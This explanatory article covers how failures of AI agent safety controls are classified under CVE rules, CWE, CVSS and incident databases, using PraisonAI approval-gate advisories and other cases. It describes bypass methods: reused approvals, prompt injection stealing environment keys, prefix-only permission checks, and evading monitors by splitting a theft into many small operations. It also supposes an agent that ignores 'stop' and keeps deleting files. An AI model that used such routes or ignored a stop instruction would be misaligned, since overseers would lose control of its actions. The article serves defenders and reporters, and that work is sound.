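# Recording failures of AI agent safety controls: CVEs, weakness classes, severity scores and AI incident databases

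## Agent safety controls and the records kept when they fail

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (a computer's command line), a browser or an email account. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the agent framework, turns some of that text into actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Developers add safety controls to the framework and its surroundings to limit, check, record or stop what the agent does. These controls are also software and can have the usual faults. For example, a check may cover one route to an action but not another, or a setting may have no effect.

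Two kinds of public record exist for failures of agent safety controls. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns identifiers to security flaws in products, and AI incident databases collect events in which AI systems did harm. The two were designed for different purposes, and neither was built around agents.

### How an action reaches a tool

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder. The framework sends the model the request and a list of the tools the model may use. The model replies with a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case the text of a shell command. The command has not run yet. The framework reads the call, finds the function with that name and runs whatever checks the developer attached to it. If they pass, the function hands the command to the operating system. The output goes back to the model, which chooses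 the next step, and this repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

Web pages, emails and files that the agent reads enter the same stream of text as the user's request. An outsider can plant text in them that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer, which is called prompt injection. This is the main reason for putting controls outside the model, since a check in the framework can still work when the model follows the planted text.

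| Control | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list | In the framework, before the tool runs | Allows or refuses tools, commands or destinations by rule |
| Approval gate ("human-in-the-loop") | In the framework, before the tool runs | Pauses the agent until a human, or a policy set by one, permits the action |
| Sandbox | Around the running tool | Confines it to certain files, network addresses and system functions |
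| Monitor | Beside the loop | Reads the agent's actions and raises an alarm or blocks them |
| Log | Alongside every step | Keeps an account of calls and results for later review |
| Stop function | Over the whole loop | Ends the run on command |

### Five ways a control breaks

A control is broken when it does not do what its supplier has led users to expect. The documentation for PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework, sets out what users should expect from its approval control. *PT-2026-53128*, from the security company Positive Technologies, summarises that documentation: approval pauses the agent before it uses a risky tool and asks a human, or a configured channel, to allow or deny it. Published advisories on PraisonAI show controls failing to do what users were led to expect in five ways.

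A control may be *absent*. PraisonAI's shell module did not filter commands or the secrets it passed to them, according to OSV's copy of the GitHub security advisory *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026). OSV is a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

A safety control may exist but be skipped. PraisonAI can run a packaged task, or "recipe", in two ways. According to GitLab's *GHSA-v847-hxxw-3pxg* (2026), one of them checked for dangerous tools before running the recipe, but the streaming route ran it without that check.

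An approval may be *forged*, meaning the control runs but accepts consent the user never gave. GitLab describes a case in which an untrusted workflow file could supply its own approval for the shell tool, and the framework accepted it.

A control may be *misled*, meaning that it checks the action but reaches the wrong result. GitLab reports that one permission list in the project's JavaScript package checked only the start of a command, so a forbidden command could get through if it followed a permitted one.

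Finally, something may have *switched off* the control. PraisonAI's chat interface loaded the administrator's approval setting, then replaced it with "auto", according to GitLab's *GHSA-qwgj-rrpj-75xm* (2026). An administrator who had chosen manual approval got no prompts and no warning of the change.

The same terms fit the other controls, though the symptoms differ. A sandbox is absent if the tool runs with all the user's rights, and skipped if one tool starts outside the boundary that contains the rest. Text inside an action can mislead a monitor, particularly when the monitor is a second language model. An agent with write access to its own log can forge entries. A stop function is skipped when it ends the main process but not a program that the agent started earlier. Failures in logs and monitors are easy to miss because the agent's work carries on normally and the only symptom is a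 missing alarm or log entry.

### One consent, many commands: CVE-2026-56074

The running example here is a fault in PraisonAI's approval gate, for which GitHub published an advisory on 10 April 2026. When the agent first tried to run a shell command, a panel showed the user the tool's name, its risk level and the exact command, and the user was asked whether to execute "this" tool. If the user agreed, the framework recorded the approval by storing only the tool's name.

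Before each later call, the framework found that name among the stored approvals and ran the command without a prompt. Consent to one harmless command therefore covered every later shell command in the same run. The approval had no time limit or maximum number of uses. According to OSV, the code contained a function for clearing stored approvals, but the part of the framework that executes tools never called it.

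The shell tool was also designed to give each command a full copy of the parent program's environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords and cloud access keys. Once the user had approved a single harmless command, a prompt-injected agent could therefore read those keys without the user seeing anything.

PraisonAI's approval gate ran and its panel displayed the command accurately, but the software then treated more as permitted than the person had read. Approval for a whole session can be reasonable if the prompt makes its extent plain, but PraisonAI's prompt implied that approval covered only the command shown. The advisory recommends either tying each approval for a critical tool to its arguments or asking every time. It also recommends removing sensitive variables from the environment.

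### Weakness, vulnerability, hazard and incident

People use these four words loosely, which causes much confusion about where to report a failure. All four can apply to the PraisonAI fault.

A *weakness* is a type of flaw, independent of any particular product. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, quotes the standard definition of a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Here the weakness is an authorization check that compares too little, which could occur in any program that grants permissions.

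A *vulnerability* is an instance of a weakness in a particular product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), someone must be able to exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also refers to conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", which matters for approval gates because they exist to enforce a policy. In this case, the vulnerability is the approval cache in PraisonAI before version 1.5.128, and the harm is to confidentiality.

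The same weakness produced a second vulnerability in the same product. NVD's *CVE-2026-60087 Detail* (2026), published on 15 July, covers versions before 1.6.78, in which approval of a harmless operation carried over to later file writes that nobody had reviewed. The earlier fix for shell commands evidently did not cover every tool, perhaps because GitHub's advisory had proposed tying approval to arguments only for tools rated "critical".

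The terms *hazard* and *incident* come from a different tradition. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights, certain legal protections, property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss.

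A hypothetical company runs the vulnerable PraisonAI with a live cloud key in its environment and lets the agent read incoming mail. This setup is a hazard. If a planted email causes the agent to reveal the key, but an engineer cancels the key before anyone uses it, the company has had a near miss, which is still a hazard. If a thief gets the key first and runs up a bill, the company has suffered an AI incident. The GitHub advisory and the CVE record describe what an attacker could do, but they name no actual victim.

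Vulnerabilities and hazards overlap but are not the same. A vulnerability belongs to a product and a range of versions, while a hazard may depend on where someone has installed the product and what they let it access. Perset and Aranda count elements of a system's design and its operating context among possible hazards, so both the faulty cache and the company's careless set-up could qualify. An agent can also be hazardous without any vulnerability in its controls, for instance when an administrator knowingly gives it more access than it needs.

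### Who writes a CVE record, and what goes into it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE Program, and the MITRE Corporation runs its secretariat. Most records come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which are organizations authorized to assign identifiers within a stated scope. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts 510 CNAs across 42 countries. Many are suppliers that cover their own products, and others are researchers, bug-bounty companies or national response teams. The CNA for the PraisonAI flaw was VulnCheck, a security company that had no part in making the framework. It published the record on 18 June 2026, almost ten weeks after GitHub's advisory.

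A CVE record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference. It should also give the fixed versions. Since 25 August 2026, the CVE Program has let a CNA temporarily omit the type if it cannot yet determine one. The required fields do not cover victims, losses or what an agent was doing when its control failed.

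The product fields can also be wrong. VulnCheck's *PraisonAI* advisory gives 1.5.128 as the first safe version. GitHub's advisory gives 4.5.128 for the package `praisonaiagents` and lists releases up to 1.5.145 as affected, so a user on 1.5.140 is safe according to VulnCheck but exposed according to GitHub. The most likely cause is a mix-up between two packages from the same project that have separate version numbers. The flaw also has a third identifier, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2946* (2026), from a database for the Python language. Problems with product data extend well beyond PraisonAI. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that CNAs had published over 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September. One specialist told him that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable software identifier.

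### What CWE, CVSS and NVD add

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a community-developed, numbered list of weakness types. A CNA picks an entry to state a flaw's root cause, and VulnCheck chose CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization", for both PraisonAI flaws. Readers can use the number to find the same kind of mistake in unrelated products, if CNAs choose consistently. The list changes over time, and CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October.

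The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. An analyst rates properties such as whether an attacker needs local access, whether a user has to take part, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability would suffer. A formula turns these ratings into the score. A short string listing the ratings accompanies the score, so readers can see how it was calculated. VulnCheck's score for the PraisonAI approval flaw is in the "medium" band.

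The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), republishes every CVE record and once aimed to add its own analysis, including scores and lists of affected products, to all of them. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025 but could not keep up. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized CVEs that meet certain criteria and no longer routinely adds a score where the CNA has supplied one. Anyone may request an exception by email. In NVD's *CVE-2026-56074 Detail* (2026), the description, score and weakness class all come from VulnCheck, and the space for NVD's own score reads "not yet provided", so the page does not offer a second opinion.

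### How an AI incident database differs

An entry in an incident database describes what happened, which AI system played a part and who was harmed. It may omit the framework's version number. Each database sets its own threshold for including an incident. The OECD wrote its definitions of incidents and hazards partly for its own AI Incidents Monitor, and left governments free to decide which ones to cover.

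CVSS scores a flaw's severity by what an attacker could achieve with it, whereas Perset and Aranda grade an incident's severity by the harm that followed. A "serious" incident involves harm such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A medium-rated approval flaw could therefore contribute to a serious incident, and a critical one might never hurt anybody. A single vulnerability may also contribute to many incidents or to none, so vulnerability and incident entries do not match one to one.

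### One failure, four possible outcomes

Whether a failed control should get a CVE and whether it belongs in an incident database are separate questions. The PraisonAI flaw as published has a CVE and no known harm, so an incident database could record it only as a hazard, if it accepts hazards. If someone had used the flaw to steal keys and run up a bill, it would fit both systems. If a user reads an accurate prompt, approves a deletion by mistake and loses a customer's data, there may be an incident without a vulnerability. And if a company finds the same caching error in a private framework before it causes harm, the failure may not be recorded in either system, because the CVE rules advise against identifiers for products that were never publicly available and many people would see no incident to report.

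## Deciding whether a broken control qualifies for a CVE

A CNA that learns of a broken control has to decide whether the fault is a vulnerability and, if so, whether to assign it a CVE identifier. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* cover the first decision in part 4.1 and the second in part 4.2. To learn what a report has to show, anyone who finds a broken control can apply the same tests before contacting a CNA.

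Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and renumbered several of them. Since version 4.0, from August 2024, the rule on changes by an authorized user has moved from 4.1.3 to 4.1.3.5, insecure defaults from 4.1.4 to 4.1.3, detection bypass from 4.1.7 to 4.1.6, and independent fixability from 4.1.10 to 4.1.9.

In the rules, "MUST" marks a requirement for a CNA, "SHOULD" a recommendation and "MAY" an option. Most of the tests for a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can reach different answers on the same report without either breaking the rules. Under Rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so borderline cases are worth reporting.

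### Is there a security impact?

The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability requires a fault that someone could exploit to do harm. Under rule 4.1.2, a CNA should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The rule's examples of impact are giving an attacker more access, making a target less available, and violating security policy in any other way.

An approval gate's failure to prompt the user is not enough by itself to qualify for a CVE. Nobody gains anything if a coding error lets an agent check the time without asking. But if the same error lets the agent run a shell command, an attacker can plant text in an email that makes the agent take actions the user never saw. A useful report therefore names the action that got past the gate and who could have caused it.

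A flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for agents, easily passes this test because its record identifies a product, the affected versions, a method of attack and a serious consequence. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the record for CVE-2026-78379, published on 25 August 2026. One of the tools runs Python code and normally asks a human for consent. In versions before 0.8.5, a request sent to it through a second tool, which runs calls in batches, could skip the consent step. An outsider who could influence the agent's prompt might then run code on the agent's host.

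In July 2026 the CVE Program held a forum on vulnerabilities that AI tools find, mostly in ordinary software. Participants complained of ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, and of findings that showed no security impact or ignored what the product was designed to defend against. People who report failed agent controls can easily make the same mistakes, because a missing safety prompt looks alarming even when the actions it lets through are harmless.

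An exploit also has to work in a realistic installation. In guidance for a pilot with research CNAs that use frontier AI, the CVE Program advises against assigning an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an unsupported installation or one with no real-world security relevance. A sandbox escape that works only after someone has removed many of the product's protections would probably not qualify under this guidance.

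Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, but the rules have no matching provision for accepting a supplier's denial.

### Unsafe defaults and deliberate changes

Many agent controls have settings, and the rules treat a setting differently depending on who chose it.

PraisonAI's gateway, a server through which other programs can reach its agents, keeps a list of tools that agents can use without human approval. According to GitHub's advisory GHSA-4wr3-f4p3-5wjh, published on 9 April 2026, anyone who could reach the gateway could by default edit this list, because the gateway asked callers to identify themselves only if the administrator had set an access token. Once someone had added the shell tool, agents could use it without review for as long as the gateway kept running. The software did not log changes to the list. The flaw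 is recorded as CVE-2026-40149, and PraisonAI fixed it in version 4.5.128.

By default, the gateway accepted connections only from its own machine, so an attacker needed code running there, such as a malicious script or a compromised software package. However, GitHub warned that a separately reported flaw in the gateway could let any website open in the user's browser carry out the same attack.

Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. Version 4.0 stated this without qualification, and version 4.2.0 adds criteria. A default qualifies if it allows direct exploitation, or if its security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. PraisonAI's open list meets the first criterion. It probably also meets the second, because few administrators would expect an approval system to accept approvals from strangers.

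A CNA may, however, exclude a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. A supplier's documentation could therefore affect whether an agent framework gets a CVE. A framework that ships with all approvals off might avoid one if the supplier makes this clear wherever it describes the feature, but probably not if the manual tells users to expect human oversight.

Insecure defaults have been contentious for some time. Version 4.0 of the CVE rules had been in force for five months by January 2025, but the CVE Board, which approves the rules, still listed a proposed vote on insecure defaults as a topic for a future meeting. According to the current rules, determinations about these defaults may attract more disputes than others.

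Rule 4.1.3.5 advises against a CVE when an authorized user makes a well-documented or commonly understood change from the default. Under this rule, a developer who turns off approval prompts by selecting a mode that approves everything, and then loses a folder, has no vulnerability to report.

The exclusion applies only if the user made the change and had a fair chance to understand it. It would not cover a setting labelled "fewer prompts" that removed all of them. It also would not cover planted text that caused an agent to edit its own permission file, since the user did not authorize that change. PraisonAI's chat interface also falls outside the exclusion because the software, not the administrator, switched off manual approval.

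### Why most monitor failures do not qualify

Any monitor will miss some misconduct, whether it applies fixed rules or uses a second language model. Under Rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability.

Antivirus scanners miss new viruses all the time, and if each miss counted as a vulnerability in the scanner, the CVE list would fill with entries that no patch could close. Likewise, an agent that spreads a theft over hundreds of ordinary file operations may defeat a monitor that has no faulty line of code. The supplier can retrain or tune the monitor but cannot publish a version without the problem. If the agent was not trying to avoid detection, the case for a CVE is weaker still, because there was no bypass.

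Version 4.0 gave one example of an exception: a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". Suppose a supplier states that its monitor blocks every outgoing message containing a cloud access key in a given format, but one gets through. Anyone can check that the claim is false, and the supplier can correct the fault. A supplier who promises only to "detect unsafe agent behaviour" has named no pattern, so a single miss does not disprove the claim. The exception therefore gave suppliers an unfortunate incentive to keep their claims vague, because precise documentation exposed them to CVEs.

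Version 4.2.0 replaced that example with two others. A bypass can now qualify if the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or if its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Candidates would include a monitor that stops reading after a fixed number of characters and one that crashes on malformed input and lets everything pass, since an engineer can identify and repair either fault.

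A control that misses a specific pattern its developer promised it would detect may still qualify for a CVE. The exceptions in rule 4.1.6 are only examples, and rule 4.4 still lists the violation of a security policy or claim among the matters left to a CNA's judgment. But the rules no longer name this exception explicitly, so a reporter would do better to find the coding error that caused the miss.

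Permission lists and sandboxes enforce exact rules, so they are not monitors in this sense, even if a supplier markets all three as "guardrails". The allowance for imperfect detection therefore does not excuse the flaw in PraisonAI's JavaScript permission list, which checked only the start of a command.

### One fault or several?

An investigation of an agent framework often finds several failures. Under rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11, the number of CVEs depends on whether a supplier could fix each fault independently. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign a single CVE.

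PraisonAI's open approval list and its approval cache (the fault in CVE-2026-56074) both let an agent run shell commands that no human had reviewed. They are separate vulnerabilities with separate CVEs because they need different fixes. The list needs a login check, and the cache needs to tie each approval to a particular command.

GitHub's advisory traces the open list to three pieces of code: a login check that did nothing without a token, an editing function that accepted any tool name, and a shortcut that approved whatever was on the list. The attack depended on all three behaviors, so a CNA should count them as one vulnerability under rule 4.1.10. GitHub proposed two alternative fixes, but either would have addressed the same flaw, so they do not call for a second CVE.

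The CNA has more freedom when a fix is incomplete, because Rule 4.2.8 allows it to treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability, with either a new identifier or the old one. VulnCheck assigned a new one, CVE-2026-60087, for the file-write approvals that PraisonAI's first fix had missed. This was more useful to users, since anyone who had installed the first fix might otherwise have assumed that the known problem was solved.

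Shared code can also reduce the number of CVEs. Ten agent products that contain the same faulty approval module share one CVE under rule 4.2.13, but each product should get its own if the teams made the same mistake separately.

### Publication, hosted services and private systems

A clear vulnerability does not always get a CVE identifier. Under rule 4.2.2.1, a CNA should assign one when it has reasonable evidence of the vulnerability, the vulnerability has been or will be disclosed publicly, and the vulnerability falls within the CNA's scope. The rule sets no minimum severity.

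Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from using the type of technology as the "sole basis" for a decision, and its examples include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report merely because it concerns an AI agent, but it can reject the same report for lack of a security impact. *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), the CVE Program's notes from an October 2024 workshop, lists neutrality about technology type among the three biggest changes in the revised rules.

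Suppose a supplier runs an agent entirely on its own servers, learns that the approval gate has been failing, and repairs it overnight. Customers have nothing to install, but the rules clearly allow a CVE, because rule 5.1.11.1 requires the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" on records that cover only products hosted this way.

OpenAI is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) says it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It generally assigns identifiers only for "important security issues" in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. It excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add a further layer of defence.

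This policy is stricter than the CVE Program's recommendations, although it does not clearly break any binding rule. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosure and an identifier where outsiders must assess a risk, or where the vulnerability could cause significant harm, even if there is no patch to install. For example, customers whose agent ran for a month with a broken approval gate may need to search their logs and replace their keys even after the supplier has repaired the server. The usual defence of the policy, that identifiers exist to help people find and install patches, does not address this need. OpenAI's word "generally" leaves room for an identifier in such a case. If a supplier declines to assign one and the flaw is already public, a body higher in the programme must decide, after giving the supplier 72 hours to respond.

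Private systems are a clearer case, because Rule 4.2.10 advises against identifiers for products that "are not and were never publicly available". If an AI laboratory builds a monitor for its own unreleased agents, the monitor gets no CVE even if it fails badly. Nobody outside the laboratory runs the software, so nobody outside needs a common name for the flaw. However, a flaw in an open-source library that the laboratory used can have a CVE, as can a flaw in a product that the supplier once sold and has since withdrawn.

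### When a model ignores "stop"

The CVE rules are hardest to apply when an agent keeps deleting files after a user tells it to stop, with no attacker involved. This case is also one of the most worrying for safety.

A fault can qualify for a CVE even if no attacker was involved. The definition covers faults that somebody could exploit, and a CNA does not have to show that anyone has. The form the instruction took matters more than whether there was an attacker.

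If the user typed "stop" into the conversation, the model read it as part of the text, and no other software enforced it. The model then failed to follow an instruction, but there was no check in the software that could have been faulty. OpenAI's policy would exclude this failure as a model safety problem involving "behavior or content", a category whose examples include policy bypasses and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Other CNAs could argue that the supplier's promise of a working stop command was a policy, and that the agent violated it. They would still have to explain how somebody could exploit the failure.

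A broken stop button in the framework is a better candidate for a CVE, for instance if it fails to end a program the agent started earlier. If planted text can make the agent start such a program, this is an ordinary software flaw with a security impact, because an attacker can keep working after the user believes everything has ended. If nobody can exploit the leftover program, it is probably a reliability bug.

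The table applies the tests to seven common cases.

| Broken control | Deciding rule | CVE? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate skipped by a code error | Definition; 4.1.2 | Yes | The skipped action has no security impact |
| Approval list that anyone could edit by default (PraisonAI, GHSA-4wr3-f4p3-5wjh) | 4.1.3 | Yes: CVE-2026-40149 | The default is consistently well documented and widely known |
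| User turned approvals off | 4.1.3.5 | No | The setting did more than its documentation stated, or someone else changed it |
| Monitor misses misconduct | 4.1.6 | Usually no | The monitor has a specific coding flaw, a fundamentally ineffective method or, arguably, a precise claim that proved false |
| Model ignores a stop instruction, no attacker | Definition; 4.1.2 | Usually no | The framework's own stop function fails in an exploitable way |
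| Hosted service, fixed on the server | 4.2.2; 4.2.3 | Eligible, but the supplier may decline | Customers need to act or assess their risk |
| Laboratory's internal control | 4.2.10 | No | The faulty code is also in a product that has been public |

### Should a model have its own CVE?

The stop case is part of a wider dispute about whether CVEs can be assigned to flaws in a model or only to flaws in the software around it.

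NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for assigning CVEs to the software around a model. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a framework loads and runs. NVIDIA says CVEs proposed for models usually concern a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property of models in general, such as a tendency to memorize training data.

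NVIDIA's main analogy for attacks on models is SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as part of a command. The database executes the command as designed, and the fault lies with the website for passing it on. In NVIDIA's view, a model under attack likewise turns inputs into outputs as usual, and the fault lies with the application for failing to restrict access, watch for malicious queries or limit the model's outputs.

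NVIDIA proposes two questions: has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users fix it? It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It makes an exception for deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data to produce a model with a hidden trigger, because the poisoned weights are a distinct file that users can identify and remove. This exception is consistent with Rule 4.1.8, which lets CNAs count products that someone has modified to be malicious.

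A flaw that affects a whole class of products can still get a CVE identifier. CVE rule 4.2.14 covers products that depend on another product's functionality or specification. If the dependent products could use it securely, each faulty implementation gets its own CVE, but if there is no secure way to use it, they all share one.

Security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, itself a CNA, had already drawn on an earlier version of that rule. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models received CVEs. Their precedent was CVE-2004-2761, which concerns MD5, a method for producing short fingerprints of files. Researchers had learned to make two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Because the weakness was in the method, it affected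 every program that relied on MD5, and one identifier covered it.

They expected the main benefit to be communication. Academic researchers knew a great deal about attacks on machine learning but had no clear way to reach the people who ran such systems, who organized their work around CVEs. Vulnerability scanners matched product versions to CVE numbers, and US federal agencies generally understood an order to patch all "known" vulnerabilities to mean those in the NVD, which required a CVE for every entry. A flaw without a CVE could therefore escape the notice of security staff even if it was well known in the research literature.

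Spring and colleagues also worked under looser rules. In 2020 the CVE Program did not apply a strict definition of a vulnerability, and a CNA could accept any newly reported flaw that had a negative impact. The present definition is stricter, but its second half, on violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy", matches word for word the CERT Coordination Center definition that Spring and colleagues quote. NVIDIA relies on the first half, about harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A semicolon joins the two halves, and it is unclear from the rules whether a fault must satisfy both. If either half is enough, a model that breaks its supplier's stated security policy could meet the definition.

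NVIDIA's practical argument is still stronger for most model behaviour. Users of MD5 could switch to a stronger method, but if every model is open to the same families of attack, as NVIDIA maintains, users have no safe model to switch to, and a CVE for one model would tell them little. The disagreement then depends on whether an application can use such a model securely. If it can, through access limits and approval gates, rule 4.2.14 assigns the CVEs to the applications that failed to use the model securely. If it cannot, the same rule would support a single shared identifier for the underlying technique, which is close to what Spring and colleagues had in mind.

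The dispute has limited practical effect on agent safety controls, because approval gates, permission lists, sandboxes and stop buttons are all part of the software around the model, and NVIDIA agrees that CVEs should apply to that software. The dispute matters when the model's own training is the only safeguard, for example when a supplier relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests.

### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

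The CVE Program has tried to clarify its position through an AI working group formed in August 2024. The group surveyed its members on which AI cases deserved a CVE, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to CVE Program notes from 22 January 2025.

On 18 February 2025 the group published a post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities". The CVE Board's minutes for the next day record that the group had already drawn on comments from a parallel group working on weakness classes and wanted more from CNAs and others in the field. The post was so far part of a consultation and did not add to the binding rules.

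In *No CVE, no problem?*, Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, summarizes the group's early conclusions on prompt injection. By his account, cases that amount to a detection bypass generally should not get a CVE, while cases that produce a classic security weakness can. His examples of such weaknesses are hidden functionality and the exposure of personal data. This account is second-hand, but it fits the rules well. The conclusion about detection bypasses follows the rule on imperfect detection, and the one about classic weaknesses follows the test for security impact.

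By October 2025 the working group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI-enabled products. It covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is also NVIDIA's position. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and saw a need for more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. Members also supported publishing worked case studies, which would probably help CNAs more than another definition.

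The rules that took effect in August 2026 contain no special test for AI. They mention AI only where they bar CNAs from deciding based on the type of technology alone. For now, a CNA assessing a broken agent control must apply the general rules.

### Is prompt injection a weakness or a vulnerability?

Prompt injection is a type of weakness, but a specific instance of it in a product can be a vulnerability. A supplier who rejects a report because prompt injection is "a weakness and not a vulnerability" can keep a legitimate flaw out of the CVE list.

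Prompt injection is a weakness, meaning a type of flaw, and CWE lists it as CWE-1427. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the entry in its copy of the list, *Common Weakness Enumeration*. According to the entry, applications may introduce the weakness when they pass trusted and untrusted instructions to a model without telling them apart. The entry names no product, so nobody could assign a CVE to it.

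But an instance of it in a particular product can be a vulnerability. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a CVE record for GitLab EE, a platform where companies store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only certain people may read. The record lists the affected versions, beginning with 16.0, and the releases that fixed the flaw. The flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is another instance. Fixing it did not require making the model immune to planted text, because the consent gate could stop the dangerous call whatever the model had read.

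Three versions of one attack show which failures qualify for a CVE. In the first, text planted on a web page leads an agent to request a dangerous command, but the approval gate stops it. The model followed the text, but there is no security impact and so no vulnerability. In the second, the text gets past a filter for suspicious instructions, and nothing else happens. This is a detection bypass, which rule 4.1.6 normally excludes. In the third, the text leads the agent to send a private file to a stranger because the application gave the agent both the file and an unrestricted way to send it. An outsider has gained access that the product should have denied, and the supplier can fix the application.

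CNAs and researchers do not draw this line consistently. Keller mentions seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might use to leak personal data, and says such cases typically get no CVE because they concern system behaviour rather than a discrete defect that a supplier can patch. Yet he also reports that the working group considered exposure of personal data among the eligible outcomes. OpenAI's reluctance to assign identifiers to server-side flaws may explain the lack of CVEs just as well, since ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers.

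The AI security company HiddenLayer published two flaws in Qodo Gen, an AI coding assistant, on 17 October 2025. The first, CVE-2025-62356, let the model read files outside the user's project because a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut in the file system, could bypass the check on file paths. The second let data leak through the assistant's web search tool, and HiddenLayer lists it only under its own number, SAI-ADV-2025-013. A faulty path check is easy to describe as a defect, whereas a search tool that sends text to the web is doing its normal job. Someone reporting a leak through such a tool has a better chance of getting a CVE if they identify the restriction the product should have enforced, rather than reporting only that the model obeyed the wrong text.

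## Choosing the weakness class

A flaw is much easier to classify once the reporter has identified the restriction that the product failed to enforce. The CNA then picks a CWE entry, which developers can use to work out what kind of mistake to look for in the rest of the product.

CWE-356 is now the closest entry for failures of approval gates. It covered missing warnings until October 2026, when MITRE, which maintains the CWE list, rewrote it to cover software that acts without a human's permission. Most published failures of approval gates are older than the rewrite, and CNAs assigned them to several other classes.

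### The four levels of CWE

CWE arranges weaknesses in a tree. MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a guide to the entries that matter most for AI products, distinguishes four levels by how much detail an entry gives about a behaviour, property, resource, technology or programming language.

A *pillar* is the most abstract level. One pillar is CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure", which covers any defence that is missing, inadequate or wrongly used. A *class*, such as CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", usually specifies one or two details and applies to any language or technology. A *base* weakness, such as CWE-356, specifies two or three details, which is enough to suggest particular ways of detecting and preventing it. A *variant* specifies three to five details and usually belongs to one language or technology. An example is CWE-95, in which a program passes outside text to a function that runs it as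 code.

(The word "class" therefore has two uses. In ordinary speech a flaw's "weakness class" is whichever CWE entry the CNA chose, at any level.)

MITRE prefers base entries for stating the root cause of a vulnerability. A pillar is too broad for a developer to know what to repair, and a variant might apply to only one language. Each entry has a note on whether CNAs may use it. MITRE allows CWE-356, discourages CWE-693, and prohibits entries that only group other entries. In the notes, MITRE also sensibly warns against forcing a flaw into a lower-level entry just to reach the preferred level, so a class-level entry that fits is better than a base entry that nearly fits.

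CNAs often ignore the advice about pillars. GCVE's *Protection Mechanism Failure* counts 1,140 records that use the pillar CWE-693. They include a flaw in Huawei's contacts module, a bypass of Apple's file quarantine, and an escape from the Python sandbox in Heym, a workflow product. Reading them all might teach a developer of an agent framework very little about approval gates.

### Classify the mistake, not the attack

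MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* separates an attack, which is what an adversary does, from the weakness that made it possible. The distinction dates from the start of CWE, which grew out of PLOVER, a March 2006 collection that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. At the time, many descriptions of flaws gave the method of attack or the damage but left out the underlying mistake.

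The same confusion arises with agents because "prompt injection", the best-known term in the field, names an attack. MITRE calls it an "attack-oriented term" that people use regardless of the underlying weakness. Attacks on agents usually start with planted text, so if CNAs classified flaws by how the attack starts, most agent flaws would fall under one entry, and that entry would not identify the code to change.

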